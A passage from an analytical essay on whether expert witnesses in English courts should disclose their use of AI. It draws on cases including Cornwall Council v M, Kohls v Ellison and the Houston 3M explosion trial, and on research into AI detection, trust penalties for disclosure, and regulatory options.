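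The argument is strongest for tasks where someone can check the result, such as finding entries in records, measuring a scan or looking for weaknesses in a finished draft. It is weaker for the opinion itself. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If that held for expert witnesses, the surgeon might not make the opinion more accurate on average, but the court would still need one to examine the roofer, answer questions under oath and take responsibility for the opinion.

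Even if AI makes each report more accurate, it could make some errors harder to find. Courts rely on opposing experts to catch each other's mistakes. Two surgeons working unaided will often go wrong in different ways, and the judge can see from their disagreement where to look more closely. If both consult the same model and its answers omit the same study, they may agree on a false point in their joint statement, which would then go unchallenged at trial. When experts meet before trial, they could guard against this by telling each other which model they used. This is a better reason to name a chatbot than any the working group gave.

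## Cases in which courts examined an expert's use of AI

Few judgments so far deal with an expert's use of AI, and most of them are American. *Cornwall Council v M*, the English case Smith mentioned at Church House, is the closest to the situation she was warning about. The expert had told the court about some of her AI use, but the court still gave her evidence less weight.

### The social worker's reports in *Cornwall*

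Judge Flexman heard the case at the Family Court in Truro in September 2026, sitting as a High Court judge. The council wanted care orders, which would give it parental responsibility for three children, called A, B and C in the judgment. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family cases to the public, reports that the court had found in April that the parents had physically abused A, B and an older sibling for a long time. The mother had since returned to her country of origin. The father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives in that country to bring up the children.

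An independent social worker wrote five parenting and kinship assessments for the case, including updates. She was an outside expert, separate from the council's social workers and from the children's guardian, who represents the children's interests. Commissioning such an expert costs money and delays a decision about the children. Courts usually give the expert's conclusions considerably more weight than the other social workers', so it matters a great deal whether the expert reached them herself.

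Her first report didn't mention AI. In the second, she answered questions about it and said she had used Microsoft Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. Her later reports contained remarks that Copilot had evidently written for her. One described a new version of the text as about half the length, free of advocacy and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another described new wording as keeping the tone "balanced and analytical" while bringing out how circumstances had changed.

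The social worker had by then assured the court that she reviewed her reports. That may have been true of the earlier reports, but the later ones contained a chatbot's comments on its own drafting, which anyone reading closely would have noticed.

The remarks also suggest that Copilot did more than correct grammar. A tool can't halve an assessment without leaving things out, and deciding what to leave out of a report on a parent is part of a social worker's judgment. According to the first remark, the new version doesn't overstate the evidence, so Copilot may also have changed how strongly the report put some points. A chatbot's description of its own edits isn't reliable proof of what it changed, so the court would have needed the earlier drafts to check.

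Flexman saw no significant issue with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or to help with spelling and grammar. He considered improving language and presentation a low-risk use that seemed to be acceptable practice, which fits the Academy of Experts' guidance. He also described Copilot as a closed, secure tool that carried no risk of publishing the family's information. JUSTICE's examples of transcripts containing things nobody said suggest that transcription needs more caution than this, particularly if a parent later disputes a quotation.

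Flexman's reading of the family rules may matter more to other experts. Practice Direction 25B sets out what an expert's report in a family case must contain, and paragraph 9.1(c) requires experts to account for a third party's involvement. Flexman said this could apply to AI as well as to people. If he is right, experts in family cases already have to disclose some uses of AI.

The requirement exists because a court needs to know which parts of a report are someone else's work. The paragraph could be read as covering only human helpers, who have qualifications and can give evidence themselves, but the court's need is greater when nobody can question the contributor. It is harder to decide where disclosure should stop, since a spell-checker is also involved in a report. Flexman's relaxed view of grammar and presentation suggests that he wouldn't expect experts to disclose everything.

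His reading doesn't bind a judge in a civil case, who would apply a different practice direction. It would still support the argument that paragraph 3.2(5) of PD 35 covers a test or measurement by AI. It would give less support to the argument that the paragraph covers a chatbot's rewording of the conclusions, because the paragraph doesn't mention drafting.

Smith said that the use of Copilot had reduced the weight the judge could give the social worker's evidence. The judge also had reports from the council, the guardian and a psychologist, and he raised no difficulties with them. The guardian supported the council's care plans but wanted the council to keep considering whether any of the children could live in the parents' home country.

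Each report might have kept some of the weight it lost if it had included a full declaration. If the social worker had said that Copilot shortened and reworded her text, the parties could have asked for the longer version and seen what Copilot had removed. She would also have had to reread the report to write the declaration, and might have found the stray remarks. A declaration is less likely to have changed the decision about the children, because the council and the guardian largely agreed. The father had the most to gain from one, because he wanted his relatives to care for the children and had no way of knowing whether the editing had removed a point in their favour.

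### An expert on misinformation cites articles that don't exist

In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to consider any of an expert's evidence because of three faulty references. The case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, concerned a state law that bans deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) in certain circumstances if their purpose is to harm a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, argued that the law violated their right to free speech and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state enforcing it while the case continued.

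The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed written declarations from two experts on misinformation, one of them a professor of communication at Stanford University. The plaintiffs' lawyers challenged the professor's sources in a filing on 16 November 2024. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute represented the plaintiffs, and its *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024) quotes the lawyers' argument that one citation "bears the hallmarks" of an AI hallucination. The professor soon confirmed that two of the articles he cited did not exist and that he had given the wrong authors for a third.

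He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and had not verified the references it supplied. Provinzino found it particularly troubling that he normally checked citations with reference software when writing academic articles but hadn't done so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury. Ellison's office said it hadn't known the citations were fake and asked to file a corrected version.

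Provinzino accepted that the professor had made an innocent mistake, and praised him and Ellison for admitting it promptly. She described his explanation as helpful, thorough and plausible. He stood by every point in the declaration, including those that rested on the fake articles. She still excluded the declaration, saying that the fake sources had shattered his credibility with the court, and did not allow the corrected one. She faulted him for failing to check the AI's output, not for using AI in research.

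Rules of evidence are less formal at the injunction stage than at trial, so Provinzino looked at the professor's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility" instead of fully analysing whether his methods were reliable. A trial judge might have assessed the professor's knowledge of deepfakes, which nobody seriously disputed, separately from his references.

The invented articles damaged the professor's standing far more than the state's case, since the state won the hearing without him. Provinzino kept the other expert's declaration. She refused the injunction on the same day, according to the case file on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* page. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in February 2026 because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place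 During Lawsuit* (2026).

If the professor had declared only that GPT-4o helped with the drafting, the fake articles would still have been in the document. A declaration that also had to describe his checks might have prevented this, because he would have noticed that he had made none. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now also have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results. Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* gives similar advice to those who instruct experts in the UK. It also warns experts not to assume that they will spot errors "by eye" because the subject is their own. The professor missed the fake articles despite his expertise in the subject.

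### The ChatGPT prompts in the Houston explosion trial

An expert witness's ChatGPT prompts became embarrassing evidence in a Houston trial in August 2026. An explosion at the Watson Grinding factory had killed three people in January 2020, after gas leaked from a hose. Survivors sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging that it had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly. 3M denied responsibility and hired the expert, an engineer, to write a report. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), he charged $475 an hour and received $90,000 for 30 pages.

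Before the trial, the survivors' lawyers questioned the engineer under oath in a session called a deposition. One of them noticed a five-page document titled "citation overlay" that looked as if AI had written it. The lawyers paused the deposition for three hours while the engineer collected his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages.

Koebler (2026) published some of the prompts in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. The engineer had asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care, and told it to show that the company was "0% at fault". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

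An engineer who has studied an explosion may properly conclude that a company isn't to blame, but this engineer gave ChatGPT that conclusion and asked for a report to support it. His question about the pictures is more ambiguous. He might have been testing whether ChatGPT could identify the equipment, but a jury could conclude that he didn't know what it was.

Accounts vary on how much of the report ChatGPT wrote. The survivors' lawyers said it wrote more than 80%, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Irish Legal News reports that large parts were identical to ChatGPT's first output. It adds that the engineer admitted in court that the chatbot had produced most of the report, but maintained that he was qualified to give evidence.

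3M tried to have its own expert disqualified. The survivors' lawyers then called him as a witness so that the jury could hear how he had prepared the report. On 10 August the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded the 24 survivors $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal.

The prompts may not have decided the case. Arnold & Itkin, the survivors' lead law firm, notes that a different jury had awarded $118 million to seven other victims in November 2025. Martínez (2026), in *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*, reported that a third jury cleared 3M in May 2026 in a claim by business and property owners. Juries had therefore disagreed about 3M's responsibility before this verdict, and nobody can tell how this jury would have decided if the engineer had written every word himself.

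A declaration could not have saved the report, because a truthful account of the engineer's prompts would have shown that he was not independent. But 3M's lawyers could have learned about the prompts before relying on the report, and then hired another expert. Plagiarism Today, whose author also works as an expert witness, points out that none of the coverage reveals whether 3M's contract with the engineer restricted his use of AI.

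An English party in 3M's position couldn't prevent the use of such a report by dropping the expert. Under rule 35.11, once a party has disclosed an expert's report, any other party may use it as evidence at the trial.

### Invented references that led to different results

*How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025), which covers American cases up to the end of 2025, concluded that experts received larger penalties for larger lapses. But the number of invented references doesn't predict the result as consistently. In *Kohls*, the court excluded an expert's evidence over two invented references, while in a case about contaminated blood-pressure drugs, the court allowed a toxicologist's report although the defendants counted ten.

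Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeal judge whom the court had appointed as a special master to handle part of the case, decided that point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) quotes his decision of 3 September 2025. He thought the false citations might justify an award of costs and questions at trial about the toxicologist's failure to verify them, but they did not justify exclusion because the opinions otherwise came from a reliable scientific method.

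The two sides disagreed about how much the false references mattered. The claimants' lawyers said the toxicologist had used an AI tool to find background literature, and that most of the errors were in two pages of general facts about a chemical. The defendants replied that he had taken wording from the non-existent articles and that his opinion on causation rested on them. They also said he had first sworn that the articles were real and that he had read them, and had admitted the truth only after repeated questions. The trial judge did not have to resolve this because she ended the claim on other grounds.

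A federal court in Tacoma was much stricter in *LeDoux v Outliers* in August 2026. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a US Army nurse had sued a company over supplements that she said contained amphetamines. Her lawyer had already been sanctioned in July for dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings.

The lawyer eventually conceded that she had also helped to prepare the expert reports. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) says the false references came from two AI tools that she claimed she didn't understand how to use, and that the experts apparently hadn't checked the references. The court excluded one expert's report because the invented references made his opinions inherently unreliable. The nurse then had too little evidence to continue, and the court permanently dismissed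 her claims.

The results seem to have differed because of how far each decision-maker thought the opinion could stand without the references. Vanaskie thought the expert's method was sound even though the footnotes were bad. He also stressed that judging an expert's credibility is partly the jury's job. The Tacoma court treated the references as a reason to distrust everything else the expert had written. Civil trials in England rarely have juries, so an English judge can more easily admit a flawed report and decide at the end how much of it to believe.

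An early declaration could have helped the toxicologist. If he had disclosed that an AI tool found part of his literature, his own side would have had a reason to check it before the defendants did. He would also have been less likely to claim under oath to have read articles that did not exist.

The expert in *LeDoux* could have declared the AI use only if he knew about it. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) advises lawyers to review their experts' reports before submitting them, but that safeguard fails if the lawyer put the false references there. The expert could have protected himself by looking up every source he cited, whoever had suggested it. The problem that troubled Waksman also arose in this American case, and the client lost her claim because of it.

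### Using a chatbot as a second opinion

Some experts have used AI only to check work they had already done. An early example is *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York decision about a family trust. The beneficiary complained that the trustee had kept a property and used it for personal travel. The beneficiary's expert said the trustee should have sold it earlier and reinvested the money, and calculated the trust's loss.

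The expert testified that he had cross-checked his figures with Copilot. According to eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert’s Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024), he couldn't recall what he had typed. Judge Jonathan Schopf then tried a calculation in Copilot and got three different answers.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court. According to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, it replied that calculations in legal matters "need to meet strict standards". The three answers are useful evidence, because a check that gives varying results can't confirm much. The reply about strict standards isn't useful evidence, because a chatbot can express caution about its own reliability whether or not its calculations are right.

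Schopf went further than the dispute required. According to Mealey's *AI Evidence Requires Frye Hearing, New York Surrogate Court Judge Says* (2024), he said that a party must disclose evidence created with AI and that the court must then hold a Frye hearing. At a Frye hearing, a New York judge decides whether specialists generally accept the method behind a piece of scientific evidence.

Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, argues that the court didn't need a special rule for AI because experts already have to explain their methods. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and one who asks a chatbot for a valuation should hand over the questions for the same reason. This is close to the argument that PD 35 already requires some disclosure. The comparison is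 limited, because a spreadsheet contains the formulas that produced each number, while a saved chatbot conversation may contain only the question and the answer.

A declaration would probably not have been enough for the expert in *Weber*, because Schopf also found his testimony speculative and thought he lacked expertise in real estate. If the expert had kept his prompt, the judge could at least have repeated his check instead of devising his own.

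In *Ferlito v Harbor Freight* (2025), a federal court in New York allowed an expert's evidence despite his use of ChatGPT. The claimant said that an axe had injured him because its maker had used only adhesive to fix the head to the handle. His expert thought that the maker should have put a pin through both. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* explains that the expert asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head only after he had finished his report. The court rejected the defendant's argument that his use of ChatGPT made his testimony unreliable.

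This expert received the AI's answer after he had written his report, so it can't have shaped what he wrote. He would have had nothing to declare under the working group's October wording. An English expert who wanted to tell the judge that ChatGPT agreed with them should disclose the question they had asked, in case its wording led ChatGPT to agree.

### How undisclosed use comes to light

Most of these experts were caught because they were careless. The social worker left the chatbot's remarks in her reports, the Stanford professor cited nonexistent articles that anyone could have searched for, and the Houston engineer produced a document that looked AI-generated. An expert who deletes such remarks and cites only real articles is much harder to catch. The cases therefore don't show how common undisclosed use is, and they probably overrepresent the most careless experts.

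The rest came out during questioning under oath. American lawyers can normally question an expert this way at a deposition, months before the trial. Parties in English civil cases don't usually get a deposition, so before trial they have to rely mainly on written questions under rule 35.6. The Houston lawyers would have found it harder to uncover this in England, even if they had noticed the same suspicious document.

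American courts haven't settled whether experts must always hand over their prompts. One of the Houston lawyers told Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, that lawyers can obtain them by subpoena, a court order to produce evidence. In another federal case, a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over an expert's prompts. *Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger* describes this as the first federal answer to the question, but the judge issued the order in a brief docket entry, without a reasoned judgment. A district judge appears to have put the order on hold on 3 June 2026.

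In English proceedings, a party who suspects that an opposing expert used AI without disclosing it can start by looking up every reference and comparing the report's wording with the sources. The party can then put a written question to the expert, such as "Did AI generate or influence the analysis in paragraph 21, and if so how?" This is arguably only a request for clarification, so it should fall within rule 35.6. An expert who answers falsely faces far more serious consequences than one who left AI out of the report.

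### What an English court could do

English judges have more experience with lawyers who misuse AI than with experts who do. In *Re A, B, C, D*, for example, Howard (2026) dealt with a lawyer's invented citations in a family case in Bournemouth. But the courts dealt with unreliable experts long before chatbots existed, and they can use the same powers to deal with experts who misuse AI.

The mildest response is to give the evidence less weight, as happened in *Cornwall*. This suits a partly sound report, because the judge can accept the scan measurement and reject the conclusion. In *Griffiths v TUI* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a party who wants the judge to reject an expert's evidence must normally challenge that evidence in cross-examination. A barrister who suspects that a chatbot wrote the conclusion should therefore put that to the expert then, rather than wait until closing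 arguments.

A judge can also exclude the report. Smith did this in *Dana UK Axle v Freudenberg* (2021), a dispute about car parts, when she refused during the trial to let a company rely on its technical experts. Their reports had not properly identified the information that the company's staff had given them. AI wasn't involved, but an expert who relies on undisclosed AI output causes much the same problem, since the other side can't see what the opinion is based on. Exclusion punishes the client as well as the expert, and could end a claim in England as it did in Tacoma. A judge would probably hesitate to exclude a report over a few bad references that the expert corrected quickly.

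Costs orders can put some of the burden on the person responsible. According to the 2014 guidance, a court may reduce or disallow an expert's fee, or penalise the lawyers who instructed the expert. In *Phillips v Symes* (2004), the High Court decided that an expert could have to pay costs personally for causing significant expense through flagrant, reckless disregard of the duty to the court, which is a high bar. In *Robinson v Liverpool University Hospitals* (2023), a High Court judge overturned an order that had made a dentist pay about £50,000 for giving an opinion supposedly outside his expertise. An expert probably wouldn't have to pay for overlooking one false reference, but might for signing a chatbot's report without reading it.

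A judge may refer an expert to a professional body such as the General Medical Council. In *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006), the Court of Appeal confirmed that experts have no immunity from professional discipline for the evidence they give. For a surgeon, the risk of losing their licence may be more serious than any costs order, but experts in fields without a regulator, such as some kinds of business valuation, don't face that risk.

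Contempt of court is for the worst cases and can lead to prison. An innocent mistake like the Stanford professor's isn't enough. In *Liverpool Victoria v Zafar* (2019), a GP had changed a medical report at a solicitor's request without seeing the patient again. The Court of Appeal said that an expert can also be in contempt for making a false statement recklessly, which means without caring whether it is true. An expert who confirms that an opinion is their own, when a chatbot supplied it and they never considered whether they agreed, could well be reckless in this sense.

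If an expert wrote "I used AI only to correct grammar" in the proposed AI declaration after a chatbot had drafted the conclusions, they would be lying about a specific fact. That would be easier to prove than a claim that the opinion wasn't truly theirs. Whether the lie could lead to contempt proceedings, as a false statement of truth can, depends on where the rule committee puts the declaration.

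## Whether disclosure is likely to work

The case for making experts disclose their use of AI rests on four premises:

1. Enough experts use AI for it to matter.
2. Courts and opposing parties often can't detect that use unaided.
3. The details in a declaration let the other side test the evidence.
4. Experts will make the declaration honestly.

There is fairly good evidence that experts use AI and that courts would struggle to detect it. It is much less certain that experts will declare it, because people who admit to using AI tend to be trusted less.

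### How many experts use AI

In September 2025, 525 experts answered Bond Solon's online *Expert witness survey 2025* (2025). A fifth had used AI in their expert work, double the share a year earlier, according to the Law Gazette. Most of these used it for research, and some counted Google searches as AI use because Google now uses AI. Others rephrased text, checked grammar or calculated results from data. One used ChatGPT as a "debating board" to challenge their own opinions.

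Several of these uses would need no declaration under the October wording, so fewer than 20% may have had anything to declare. But some experts may have used AI without noticing, or preferred not to admit it.

*Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reported the first estimate of the number of expert witnesses in the UK, from research commissioned by the Expert Witness Institute. About 31,000 people do the work, 7,500 of them regularly. If 20% of each group had used AI by September 2025, as in the survey, that would be about 6,200 experts, including 1,500 of the regulars.

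The 20% figure is rough. A random sample of 525 would put the true share within about three or four percentage points of it, but Bond Solon has not described how it recruited its respondents. The company trains expert witnesses, so it may have reached mainly its own customers, who probably know the rules better than most. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in medicine or healthcare, whereas doctors make up 40% of the workforce, though counting other health professions would narrow that gap.

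The figure is also more than a year old. Bond Solon had apparently not published a 2026 edition by early December, and a share that doubled in a year has probably kept rising. The Law Gazette contrasts the 20% with a KPMG study in which 65% of UK workers intentionally used AI for work. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, 94% used AI. LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in a high number, but even a much lower one would mean that many experts receive documents AI helped write.

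About 74 people (14%) said they would accept instructions that came with an AI-drafted report. The question was hypothetical, so their answers don't show how often solicitors send such drafts. They do suggest that a minority of experts see no serious problem with the practice Waksman condemned.

### Whether courts can detect AI use unaided

AI detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it, do well on text that comes straight from a model. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two detectors caught 91% to 94% of such text while wrongly flagging 1% of human writing. When a model had rewritten something a person wrote, the same detectors caught only 15% to 31%. If an expert wrote a rough opinion and asked a chatbot to strengthen it, detectors would probably miss the chatbot's involvement.

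Other detectors are more sensitive, but they also flag harmless editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of research papers. When AI lightly edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots existed, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. The detectors also flagged 9% to 15% of recent abstracts in their original form, although some of those authors may have used AI.

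Suppose a court ran Pangram on 1,000 expert reports. A chatbot drafted 100 of them, and experts wrote another 200 themselves before using AI to tidy the wording. Pangram caught between 86% and 90% of full AI rewrites in the test, so it might flag about 88 of the drafted reports. It would also flag about 128 of the tidied ones, though those experts had nothing to declare. The test used abstracts, so the rates for expert reports could differ, but a judge could not safely treat a flag as proof that a chatbot drafted a report. A clean result would not prove much either, because fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites were detectable after being run through humanizers, programs that reword AI text to look more natural.

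Even a perfect detector would examine only the prose. It couldn't reveal that a chatbot's answer had moved the surgeon's estimate from 40% to 60%, or that the surgeon had relied on an AI summary of the medical records. Often only the expert knows how AI affected the report, which is the best argument for requiring experts to explain it.

### Whether a declaration helps the other side test the evidence

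An expert's prompts can be revealing, as the Houston trial showed, but only if somebody kept them. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a recent American case in which an expert's team used prompts to pick which documents she would review. A district judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, which federal rules require a party to disclose, but the team had kept no complete record of them.

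The judge's reasoning extends disclosure to AI searches of documents, which the Civil Justice Council's working group had doubted anyone needed to know about. There is a good argument for this, because an expert can't weigh a document that a badly written prompt excluded. Under Birss's distinction, experts in England would have a narrower duty and would need to disclose the search only if they claimed to have seen everything important. On either view, an expert who deleted the prompts would have trouble showing that the search was sound.

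The expert in *Weber* couldn't recall his prompts. According to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*, he also couldn't explain what sources Copilot relies on or how it uses them. Few experts could explain that about a general chatbot, but they can all save their prompts. A rule that required experts to declare their use of AI but not to keep a record of their prompts would therefore leave out the part of disclosure that is easier to provide and more useful.

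A declaration is also useful only if someone can interpret it. The other side's expert is usually best placed to do that, but there isn't one when the parties share a single joint expert. More than 60% of the experts in the workforce research said they act as single joint experts, and only half of those had trained for the role. The parties can send a single joint expert written questions, but may have no specialist to suggest what to ask. In these cases, the most useful statement in a declaration is one a judge can act on without medical training, such as "I have not read the other records in full."

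### Whether experts will comply

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study management and marketing at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in every one (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

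Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, so requiring disclosure would not by itself remove the penalty. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

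In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosure lowers trust. They analysed written interviews about AI use, then ran and repeated an experiment with short invented scenarios. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. The person then seemed less committed to the work and less authentic, which lowered trust. By "authentic" they meant partly that the work still reflected the person's own judgment. Smith also worries that experts' work may not reflect their own judgment, so a judge who trusts an expert less after a disclosure may be responding to a real risk.

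*Hypothetical Courtroom* supports the same conclusion. Participants read one of four accounts of a trial involving a psychopathic defendant and rated the expert's credibility. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned that the expert had used AI. But the participants imagined themselves as jurors, and judges decide nearly all English civil cases. Nobody appears to have run the experiment on judges, who have a full report to assess and must give reasons for rejecting it.

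The trust penalty gives experts a reason to stay silent. Let *D* be the credibility an expert loses by disclosing, *E* the larger loss if someone else exposes the use, and *p* the chance of exposure. Silence costs less on average when:

*p* × *E* < *D*

To use invented numbers, if an expert would lose 20 points of credibility by disclosing AI use and 60 by being exposed, they would lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was below one in three. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party is the worst outcome for trust, but the detector tests suggest that the chance of exposure is low for an expert who rewrites a chatbot's text. A binding rule would mainly increase the loss from exposure, because an expert who might lose a medical licence or face contempt proceedings has far more to lose than credibility in one case. If that loss were 400 points, staying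 silent would be the better choice for the expert only when the chance of exposure was below 5%.

Most experts probably don't make this calculation, and may instead decide that their use of AI doesn't need disclosing. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, which found two likely reasons for not disclosing AI use: researchers had judged the use appropriate themselves, and using AI had become normal. Neither reason involves an intention to deceive. A clear rule would help with both, because it would leave less of the decision about what to disclose to the expert.

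Experts also have to know about the duty. The roughly 750 experts who attended the 2025 Bond Solon conference are about 2% of the UK's expert witnesses. Hilborne reports that 41% of experts hold no expert witness qualification and that the largest group, 36%, spend at most a fifth of their working time on cases. A surgeon who writes two reports a year may never hear of Smith's speech, but is more likely to notice a requirement in PD 35, because experts already have to confirm in every report that they know what it requires.

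The October recommendation is weak here because it requires no declaration from experts whose reports AI did not shape. A report without one could mean that the expert didn't use AI, used it harmlessly, forgot to declare it or chose to hide it. If every expert had to answer yes or no, forgetting would be harder, and hiding AI use would require a false statement. A "no" would still depend on what the expert counts as influence, but the rule committee could add this question with almost no effort.

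### Honest experts may be penalised

If disclosure lowers trust, it may put honest experts at a disadvantage. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty can fall selectively on people who comply, even when their work is just as good, and can encourage others to conceal what they do. Experts also depend on solicitors for work, and solicitors may prefer to hire someone whose report discloses no AI use for the other side's barrister to ask about.

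Part of this loss is justified. If the surgeon relied on an AI summary without reading the records, the report deserves less weight than one based on the full records, and the judge can recognise this only if the surgeon admits it. The loss is unfair when the use of AI did no harm. The few judgments so far are mildly reassuring, since the judges in *Cornwall* and *Ferlito* did not object to harmless uses.

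Research on readers is also more encouraging than the Arizona experiments. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* describes a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, in which people read research abstracts with different statements about who had written them. Without a statement, readers speculated about whether AI was involved. A statement settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy, although they trusted abstracts written entirely by AI the least. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with three levels of detail about AI use. Not every disclosure reduced their trust.

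The results may differ because readers start from different assumptions. Someone who assumes that a person did the work alone will be disappointed to learn about AI. Someone who already suspects AI may be relieved to learn that it only edited the text. Judges are likely to become more suspicious as AI use spreads, and silence will then protect an expert less. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* says it is unclear whether the penalty found in the university's experiments will fade.

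For now, the rule committee can't prevent the penalty, but it can avoid making it worse. If experts had to declare trivial uses, judges would see many statements about grammar checks that look alarming, and careful experts would suffer most. This is a good reason to limit the duty to substantive content.

### Declarations may become boilerplate

If experts adopt AI as widely as lawyers have, nearly every report will contain a declaration. Experts may then copy the same paragraph from one report to the next, and judges may stop reading it. Reports already end with a standard statement that the expert understands the duty to the court, and a reader can learn almost nothing from it about how well the expert fulfilled that duty.

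Academic authors can also be vague about their use of AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports on four design sessions in which 11 participants sketched forms for disclosing AI use in papers. Participants often saw disclosure as an "honour" system, because nobody verified it. Several worried about how readers would react, so they preferred to describe their use of AI in abstract terms, and one planned to "keep it high level". The study was small and didn't involve a court, but expert witnesses face the same temptation and have more at stake.

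The best way to prevent boilerplate disclosure is to require details specific to each report. An expert could paste "I have reviewed all AI output" into every report, but not "the model missed an entry about shoulder pain, which I discuss in paragraph 15". A vague paragraph would fail the working group's test of allowing effective scrutiny, and the other side could ask the judge to order a better one. It is unclear whether judges will make such orders in routine cases. Hilborne reports that 29% of experts have more than 100 engagements a year. Many of them are probably doctors in whiplash claims, and nobody is likely to argue over the wording of every report.

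Boilerplate and the trust penalty may be worst at different times. While AI use is unusual, admitting it reduces trust in the expert but is informative. Once AI use is normal, the penalty is smaller and the admission is less informative, so the paragraph numbers and checks become the only useful part of the declaration. The working group's focus on the result of AI use will suit that later stage better than a rule requiring experts only to state that they used it.

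### Disputes about AI may add cost

Fuller disclosure gives the parties more to argue about. The Houston engineer's ChatGPT logs ran to 350 pages. An opposing expert who spent two minutes on each page and charged £239 an hour, the average rate for writing civil reports in the 2025 survey, would charge about £2,800 to read them. That might be worthwhile in a claim for millions of pounds, but not in one for £15,000. The party with more money could also use requests for logs to wear down the other.

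There is some evidence that AI doesn't inevitably cause such fights. Lawyers have for years used software to sort through the documents each side must show the other. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council said, on anecdotal evidence, that the parties seemed to be cooperating over the use of AI for this, and that it knew of no dispute in which a court had needed to intervene. But lawyers have more reason to fight over expert reports, because discrediting the other side's expert can win a case, whereas both sides save money when software sorts their documents.

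Disclosure can also save money. If the surgeon's report states how the AI summary was checked, the defendant's solicitor may not need to ask. And a problem discovered before trial is cheaper to deal with than one discovered during cross-examination, when the party may have no time to find another expert.

The rule committee could limit the cost by protecting prompts as rule 35.10(4) protects an expert's instructions. The other side would normally get only the declaration, but could ask for the prompts if the declaration seemed incomplete or wrong. This would also give experts a reason to write a full declaration, because a vague one would make them more likely to lose the protection.

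### Prohibition, permission and existing duties

| Approach | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Any use that an opponent can prove, harmless or not | Hidden use, and errors that a good AI tool would have found |
| Prior permission | Unsuitable uses that experts plan in advance | Hidden use, and uses that experts think of later |
| Existing duties alone | Invented sources, and opinions that collapse under questioning | Influence that leaves no trace in the report |
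| Disclosure | Uses that honest experts would otherwise not have mentioned | Deliberate concealment, and influence the expert hasn't noticed |

A ban would be the simplest rule to state and would best express Smith's concern for independent judgment. But it wouldn't make AI use easier to detect, and it would give experts a stronger reason to hide it, since disclosing it would mean admitting they broke the rule. Experts who obeyed would also lose useful tools, such as the scanning model.

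Requiring permission, as New South Wales does for some uses of AI in litigation, lets a judge set conditions before anyone spends money. The judge could allow the scanning model, for example, if the surgeon kept the scan and the software version. But each application would take time, and the judge would have to assess the tool before seeing what it produced. A permission rule may still suit a rare and expensive use, such as a simulation of the roofer's fall that both sides' experts will need to examine.

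Relying on existing duties adds no new burden, and several careless experts have already been caught that way. This approach works well once somebody suspects a problem, but it does little about experts who never mention an AI summary because they sincerely believe it was just a convenience. Such experts are probably more common than dishonest ones.

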